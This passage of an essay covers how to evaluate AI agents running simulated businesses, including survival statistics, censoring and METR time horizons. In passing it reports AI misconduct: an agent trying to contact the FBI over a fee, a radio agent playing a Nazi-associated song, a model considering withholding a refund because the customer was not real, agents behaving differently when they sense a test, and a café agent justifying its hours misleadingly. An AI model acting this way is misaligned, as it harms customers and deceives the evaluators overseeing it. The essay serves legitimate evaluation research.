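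Fan and colleagues disclose all of this. They list bankrupt runs next to the mean, plot every run, and separately rank the models by the share of their peak money they lost. GPT-5.5 ranks 16th by that measure and Claude Opus 4.8 ranks second. The problem affects readers who look only at the main ranking.

A single success can also raise the mean in the lending simulation. GLM-5 came second among the AI models with a mean of $29.2 million, although four of its five companies failed and scored zero. The fifth scored about $146 million, close to the human experts' average of $152 million. GLM-5's median score was zero, the same as that of a model whose companies all failed.

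One of the smallest models did well in that test. Qwen3.5-9B's average score was 4.9 times that of Qwen3.5-397B, which has about 44 times as many parameters. Most of the difference comes from survival. Four of the smaller model's five companies survived, compared with one of the larger model's five, and the smaller model's survivors scored only about 1.2 times as much on average as the larger model's. This is weak evidence because each model had only five runs. If companies run by either model were equally likely to survive and five of the ten did, the smaller model would have at least four of the survivors about 10% of the time.

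Backlund and Petersson report each model's worst run next to its mean. OpenAI's o3-mini ranked second among the AI models by mean ($907) but fifth by worst run ($369). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest mean of the AI models ($2,218), but its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to restock before its order had arrived, declared the business closed, and then tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee. These models are now old. A successor test, Vending-Bench 2, extends the run to a full year and adds dishonest suppliers.

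### Runs missing from the record

For the supermarket results, Zhang and colleagues tried up to three ways of prompting each model and reported only the run in which the store survived longest, using final net worth and sales to break ties. They state that the results show the best behavior they observed, not the average.

If a model has a 30% chance of keeping the store open for 180 days in any one run, the longest of three runs has a 66% chance of lasting that long. The comparison between models is also uneven. Because of the cost, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with only one of the three methods, so it had fewer chances to produce a long run.

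Even in their best runs, only two of the seven models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lasted 180 days. They finished with 24,351 and 10,121, both below the 30,000 they started with. A fixed set of rules with access to hidden information about suppliers finished with 131,510, so the store could be profitable. Reporting only the best run makes the models look better than they are, which strengthens the finding that most of them failed, but it leaves no way to estimate how often a given model would fail.

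In the online store test, bankrupt runs count in the final ranking but drop out of the graph of average money over the year. GPT-5.5's line rises after day 17 because it averages only the three remaining runs. Fan and colleagues switch to a dashed line to warn readers. If the ranking had also left out the two bankrupt runs, GPT-5.5's final average would have been ¥1.18 million, putting it second, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 with ¥805,000.

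### Cash reserves and growth

An online store that keeps cash in the bank can survive a delay or a bad purchase, but that cash earns nothing. The table shows this trade-off for ten of the 18 models. The lowest balance is the smallest amount in the bank on any morning of a run, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Lowest bank balance | Mean final money | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥700 | ¥1,431,000 | 0 of 5 |
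| Fable 5 | ¥1,300 | ¥805,000 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −¥3,500 | ¥702,000 | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥11,100 | ¥498,000 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥23,600 | ¥416,000 | 0 of 5 |
| GLM 5.2 (high) | ¥47,700 | ¥301,000 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −¥600 | ¥258,000 | 2 of 5 |
| GLM 5.1 | ¥57,300 | ¥226,000 | 0 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | ¥67,000 | ¥190,000 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | −¥4,600 | ¥1,100 | 4 of 5 |

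GLM 5.2 (high), GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank throughout every run. They never came close to bankruptcy, but they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. Among the 14 models that never went bankrupt, the two that earned the most had the smallest reserves.

Small reserves did not produce growth by themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-Plus ran their accounts just as low and earned much less. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus opened four stores on the first day and spent three-fifths of its money on stock it couldn't sell. Half of its orders went to dishonest suppliers. The account stayed positive until May and the run ended in bankruptcy after 130 days, so a three-month test would have missed the failure.

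The agents could have avoided some of the danger by withdrawing sales money promptly, without buying less stock or slowing their growth. Across all 90 runs, there were 177 mornings with an overdrawn account, and on 66 of them the agent had already received enough sales money to cover the shortfall but hadn't withdrawn it.

In the lending simulation, the human experts had both the largest reserves and the highest scores, partly because of how the score is calculated. The score is five times the last year's revenue plus the cash in the bank, minus a small charge for using tools. It doesn't deduct outstanding debt or the share of the company that new investors own. The experts raised $207 million on average and ended with $137 million in cash, which made up about 90% of their score. A company that raises money and leaves it in the bank therefore gains points as well as safety. The online stores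 can't raise money from investors, so they give a better picture of the trade-off between keeping reserves and scoring well.

### High earners that did not fail

High earnings do not have to come with a high risk of bankruptcy. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first in the online store test with no failures, and it ranks first by mean, median and geometric mean. The published mean and spread imply that its worst run ended with at least ¥860,000, more than any other model's mean.

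GPT-5.6 Sol never went bankrupt in its five runs, but its account was overdrawn on seven mornings, though never ten in a row. Across all models, the account was overdrawn at some point in 17 runs, and ten of those runs ended in bankruptcy. The agents had no tool for checking how many overdrawn mornings they had accumulated. Counting only bankruptcies would make GPT-5.6 Sol's record look equal to that of a model that never ran short of money.

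Yan and colleagues found an even closer match between profit and survival. They ran 27 simulated markets and collected 24 results for each of nine entrants. In each market, eight companies start with $500,000 in cash each and sell to the same customers, so one company's price cut can take sales from the others.

| Entrant | Mean gain or loss | Bankruptcies in 24 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $117,000 | 0 |
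| GPT-5.6 Sol | $98,000 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $8,000 | 0 |
| Fixed rules, no AI model | −$47,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | 9 |

None of the top four entrants went bankrupt, although the fourth is a set of fixed rules that the researchers chose by testing many alternatives in simulation. All 16 bankruptcies were among entrants that lost money on average. The averages include the failed companies, so this test doesn't show results inflated by rare winners or missing runs.

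The results probably differ from those of the online stores because the gains are smaller. GPT-6 Astra's mean gain was about 23% of its company's starting value, while GPT-5.5's successful stores multiplied their money almost twelvefold. When gains are this small, the mean can be high only if bankruptcies are rare. For example, a company that gains $117,000 when it survives and loses its whole starting value of $516,000 when it fails will lose money on average if it fails more than about 18% of the time.

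An agent could avoid bankruptcy and still manage a company badly. Gemini 3.8 Flash never went bankrupt, but it lost more on average than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which went bankrupt once. Of the 216 company results, 145 were losses and only 16 were bankruptcies.

The scoring may still reward decisions that would harm a company after day 500. The final score includes cash and stock but not production capacity, customer goodwill or unfinished projects. An agent that knew the closing date could raise its score by ending investment in those three, much as the delivery robot's planner took the risky route for its last 11 trips.

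All of these records are too small to rule out a serious risk. A model with a 20% chance of bankruptcy per year would avoid bankruptcy in five separate years about a third of the time. The 24 results for each entrant in the market test are less informative than 24 independent trials, because they cover only three sets of random economic conditions and mostly the same rivals.

More runs of the same simulation would measure a model's reliability only under that simulation's conditions. In the online store test, every run has the same promotions, storms and supply problems on the same dates, and two agents that took identical actions would normally finish with the same money. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but if the calendar contains no year-end slump in demand, no number of runs will show that a model would fail in one. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves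 out extreme events such as a complete freeze in lending or several years without new investment.

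## How long an evaluation must run and what it should report

GPT-6 Astra's company survived all 24 runs in the simulated market, but every run stopped on day 500. The results show only that the company would have failed after day 500, if at all. Statisticians call such runs right-censored. Medical trials also produce right-censored data, because they usually end while many patients are still alive.

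If a test ends before every robot has crashed, the owner can estimate how many trips a robot lasts on average by dividing all the trips made, including those by robots still working, by the number of wrecks. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots take the direct route, with its 1% chance of a wreck per trip, and the owner stops the test after 50 trips. By then about 395 robots have crashed, on their 23rd trip on average, and 605 are still working. Dividing the 39,500 trips made by the 395 wrecks gives 100, the true average. The estimate is too low if the owner averages only the robots that crashed (23 trips) or treats the other 605 as if they had crashed on trip 50 (about 40 trips).

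This division assumes a constant hazard. If the hazard may change, an evaluator can use the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies the shares of remaining runs that survive each failure date. Suppose ten agents start, one fails on day 30, two run out of computing budget on day 50, and one of the remaining seven fails on day 80. The estimated chance of surviving 80 days is 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%. The two agents that ran out of budget count as survivors on day 30 and are left out of the day 80 share.

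The method fails if the reason for stopping a run is related to the danger. An operator who halts every run in which the bank account is nearly empty leaves only the runs with more money, so the survival estimate is too high.

### What a clean record can prove

If a policy has a hazard of p per trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who has seen n clean trials can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The limit is where

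(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. To show that a hazard is below 1% takes 299 clean trials.

| Clean trials | Highest hazard still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The business simulations usually use five runs, and five runs without a bankruptcy are therefore compatible with a model that goes bankrupt in almost half of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's 24 runs are compatible with a 12% risk per run, even if they all count as independent.

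One failure raises the number of trials needed to rule out a 1% hazard at 95% confidence from 299 to 473. Restarting the count after a failure makes the test unreliable, because a policy with a 1% hazard has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt and will eventually complete 299 trials without a failure if the evaluator keeps restarting. If a developer submits 20 such policies, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

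The rule of three limits the hazard but doesn't give the chance that the next run will be clean. For that, an evaluator needs a prior, meaning a view of which hazards were likely before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered software that has run for a time t without failing. If every constant failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, then

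chance of surviving a further time s = t / (t + s)

After a year without failure, the chance of another such year is only 50%. To be 95% sure of one more year without failure, the evaluator must first observe 19 such years.

The answer depends heavily on the prior. Suppose an evaluator gives the delivery robot an even chance of having no hazard, and otherwise considers every hazard equally likely. After 299 clean trips, the chance of another 299 is 99.8% instead of about 50%. Almost all of that confidence comes from the initial belief that the robot might have no hazard. The evaluator would have to justify that belief in some other way, for example from the robot's design. Littlewood and Strigini likewise concluded that testing alone can't establish the extremely low failure rates expected of aircraft controls. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would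 take about 340,000 years of clean operation.

### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives this calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Once deaths occur, estimating their rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive.

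Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. That is almost six times what Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would cover in a year, but less than half of the 275 million. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet can measure its injury rate far sooner. The injury rate helps estimate the risk of deaths only to the extent that injuries and deaths have the same causes.

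Miles driven with old software are weaker evidence about new software. If an update could have introduced a new fault, the evaluator has to restart the mile count for that fault.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

If the hazard is constant, a hundred cars driving one mile each count the same as one car driving a hundred miles, so a fleet can collect miles quickly. They don't count the same when the danger depends on how long a run has lasted or on changes during the run, such as wear, growing debt or a shrinking cash reserve.

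Suppose an evaluator can run 3,000 trips in total. The table gives the chance of discovering each of three dangers. The first is a constant hazard of 0.1% per trip. The second is a part that wears out, adding no hazard for the first 500 trips and 0.2% per trip after that. The third is a bad site, where every robot crashes within ten trips. One site in 20 is bad, and each run takes place at a different site.

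| How the evaluator divides 3,000 trips | Constant hazard | Worn part | Bad site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 runs of 10 trips | 95% | 0% | practically 100% |
| 30 runs of 100 trips | 95% | 0% | 79% |
| 3 runs of 1,000 trips | 95% | 95% | 14% |

Even a million runs of ten trips would not reveal the worn part. An evaluator who doesn't know which danger to expect therefore needs some long runs and many short ones.

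METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes a similar distinction for software work. Debugging a complex system over many hours counts as one long task, because each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier work. A thousand one-hour math problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them separately.

The slowest process that could cause a failure is a better guide to run length than a round number of steps. Han and colleagues chose 132 months for their lending simulation so that each company would go through expansion, neutral conditions and recession. Thousands of two-year runs would have measured performance in the good years precisely but missed the recession.

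### Starting where the danger is

If a danger appears only late in a run, an evaluator can start the test from a late state. For example, the evaluator can use a robot with a worn part to see in a short run what happens after trip 500, or start a simulated company in a recession with a month's cash left.

Backlund and Petersson, who built the vending machine test, have since used AI agents to run a real store, a café and several radio stations through their company, Andon Labs. At one station, a listener asked for a song closely associated with Nazi marches, and the agent, which used Google's Gemini, played it. One incident can't show how often this failure happens, so the company copied the station's real history up to a chosen point and simulated what followed 25 times for each model. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and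 GPT-5.5 never played it, though 25 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 11%.

Starting from a real history also made the agents less likely to show signs of recognizing a simulation, especially in the first few turns. An agent may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. In an ordinary simulation, Anthropic's Fable considered withholding a refund for a defective product because the customer wasn't real.

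A test that starts after trouble has begun measures only the risk from that point on. To get the overall risk, the evaluator also has to know how often ordinary runs reach that state. Multilevel splitting estimates both. Suppose that in a year, one online store in ten loses half its cash, one in ten of those stores loses almost all of it, and one in ten of those goes bankrupt, so the overall risk is one in 1,000. An evaluator who simulates 900 ordinary years has a 41% chance of seeing no bankruptcies. If the evaluator instead divides the 900 runs equally among the three stages, and starts the second and third stages from states that earlier runs reached, about 30 of the 300 runs in each stage will reach the next level of loss. Multiplying the fractions that do so in each stage typically gives an estimate within about 30% of the true risk.

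This works only when ruin comes in stages. If one enormous claim ruins an insurer, there are no intermediate states to start from.

Another approach extrapolates from the worst cases in a small sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test question would produce a harmful answer. They used the pattern among the highest probabilities to predict the worst risk in a larger set of questions, and their forecasts worked for sets up to a thousand times as large. But the method assumes that the larger set contains the same kind of questions, so it can't predict a danger that arises only after an agent has been working for months.

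### What METR's time horizons reveal about hazard

The best-known data on how AI performance changes with task length come from the evaluation group METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time human experts take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

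In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. If H is the 50% horizon, then

chance of completing a task of length t = 2^(−t/H)

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. By the same formula, a task with a 99% chance of success can be only ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about 1/70, as long as one with a 50% chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 99% horizon would have been about 51 seconds. Above 50%, METR had measured only the 80% horizon, which it estimated at 15 minutes, while the formula predicts 19.

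In February 2026, Ord withdrew the idea of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis of METR's data did not support it. The new model replaces t/H with (t/H)^k, where k = 1 means a constant hazard and a smaller k means the hazard falls as the task goes on. The value of k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

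| Length of task compared with the 50% horizon | Success, constant hazard | Success, k = 0.6 | Success, k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/70 | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

With a falling hazard, agents do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought and worse on short ones. At k = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon. But METR's curve fits the data slightly better, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

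The falling hazard doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes safer as it works. METR compares separate tasks of different lengths, and the model may be unable to do some of them. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If every minute carried the same random risk, all six runs would have the same result in at most 7% of these tasks, not two-thirds. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from differences between tasks. A mix of tasks the model can and can't do produces a falling hazard even if nothing changes during a run, as did the fleet of delivery robots in which half had a faulty part.

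Difficulty doesn't rise smoothly with task length either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If the hazard were constant, a model that completes 95% of 2-minute tasks would complete only 46% of 30-minute ones.

METR's headline figures are now close to the limit of what its tasks can measure. When it introduced a larger set of tasks in January, METR (2026) found that the long-run doubling time of the 50% horizon was still 196 days. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)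 reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon would be about ten minutes with a constant hazard and 37 seconds with k = 0.6. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could change the result. By the rule of three, demonstrating 99% success at a single task length would take 299 attempts without a failure, more than the total number of tasks in Fithian's analysis. Repeating the same tasks wouldn't help much, since a model tends to get the same result each time.

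Censoring also affects the human data. METR usually averages the times of only the people who finished a task. This excludes someone who gave up after six hours, even though the attempt shows that the task would have taken them longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10%.

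The choice of tasks can matter far more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have completed, and METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work.

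None of these figures measures the risk of catastrophe. Failing one of METR's tasks doesn't set a model back on the next, whereas bankruptcy would stop a company from continuing at all.

### Choosing what to report

In the delivery robot example, which route looks better depends on the measure. The table compares the two routes after 1,000 steps, when the safe route is the better long-term choice but still has the lower expected total.

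| Measure after 1,000 steps | Direct route | Safe route | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots still working | 37% | 100% | How much they earned |
| Median total | 6,120 | 4,000 | How bad the worst runs were |
| Mean total, wrecks included | 5,649 | 4,000 | How many robots crashed |
| Mean reward in the last 100 steps, wrecks included | 345 | 400 | Everything earned earlier |
| Largest drawdown in the total | 0 | 0 | Losses that only stop future rewards |

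The mean and the median are both higher for the direct route, but the reward over the last 100 steps, with each wrecked robot counted as zero, is already higher for the safe one. This measure takes no extra work to calculate, and if the total is high while recent reward is falling, that is a good reason to extend the test. In the coin game, however, it fails along with the mean, because rare winners dominate both.

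A survival curve shows the share of runs still going at each point, so it reveals late failures that a single survival rate would miss. The end of the curve can be based on very few runs, so readers need to know how many were left. The curve also doesn't distinguish a rich survivor from one that is about to go bankrupt.

The growth rate corrects for rare winners when gains compound, but evaluators must assign a value to ruin before they can include a bankrupt run. Drawdown can give warning before a failure, as the lender's falling cash balance did. But it leaves out losses that haven't happened yet, such as the crash that would have wiped out Lo's imaginary hedge fund.

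Another useful figure is the loss per catastrophe at which two policies are equally good. After 1,000 steps, robots on the direct route have earned 1,649 more points on average than those on the safe route, but 63% have been wrecked, so the gain is about 2,600 points per wreck. An owner who would lose more than that from a wreck, not counting missed trips, should already prefer the safe route. The owner can judge this without agreeing with the evaluator about what a robot is worth. However, the figure changes with the length of the test and doesn't account for who bears the loss. An owner may lose very little from a wreck that injures a passer-by.

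An evaluator can let readers calculate all of these measures by listing, for each run, its start, its end, the reason it stopped and its balance over time. With such a list for the lending simulation, readers wouldn't have to reconstruct the bankruptcy dates from averages.

### Cost, closing dates and inaction

Long runs are expensive. Even with tasks that take people hours rather than months, METR needs about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. An evaluator can save money by giving long runs only to the models that do best in short ones, but this can eliminate a cautious model that would have overtaken the others later. Using short runs only to reject models that fail early is safer. Starting some runs in late or stressed states also saves money, provided the evaluator has enough full-length runs to know how often those states occur.

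A second objection is that an agent that knows the closing date can take risks just before it, as the delivery robot's planner did. The evaluator could instead end the test at random, with a 1 in 1,000 chance after each trip. An average of about 1,000 trips would then always remain, each worth 80 points on the safe route, so the planner would never take the direct one. Random endings prevent the last-minute risk as long as the average test lasts more than about 12 trips. With a 1 in 1,000 chance, however, 63% of the tests end before trip 1,000, so fewer runs reach the late dangers. The evaluator could also keep the fixed date and remove the reason for the last-minute risk by adding at least 910 points for every robot still intact at the end.

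The last objection is that a score for survival alone rewards doing nothing, since a parked delivery robot never crashes. Han and colleagues avoid this by ranking only the surviving companies, by value. Inaction is also dangerous in their simulation, where GPT-5.4 did almost nothing and lost the company in all five runs. Where doing nothing is safe, evaluators can include an idle agent in the results so that readers can see how much of a model's survival required skill.

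When an agent doesn't act, there is also no record of what it would have gained by acting. When Backlund and Petersson's team asked the agent running their café to justify its opening hours, it replied that there were no sales at other times, but the café had never been open at those times.
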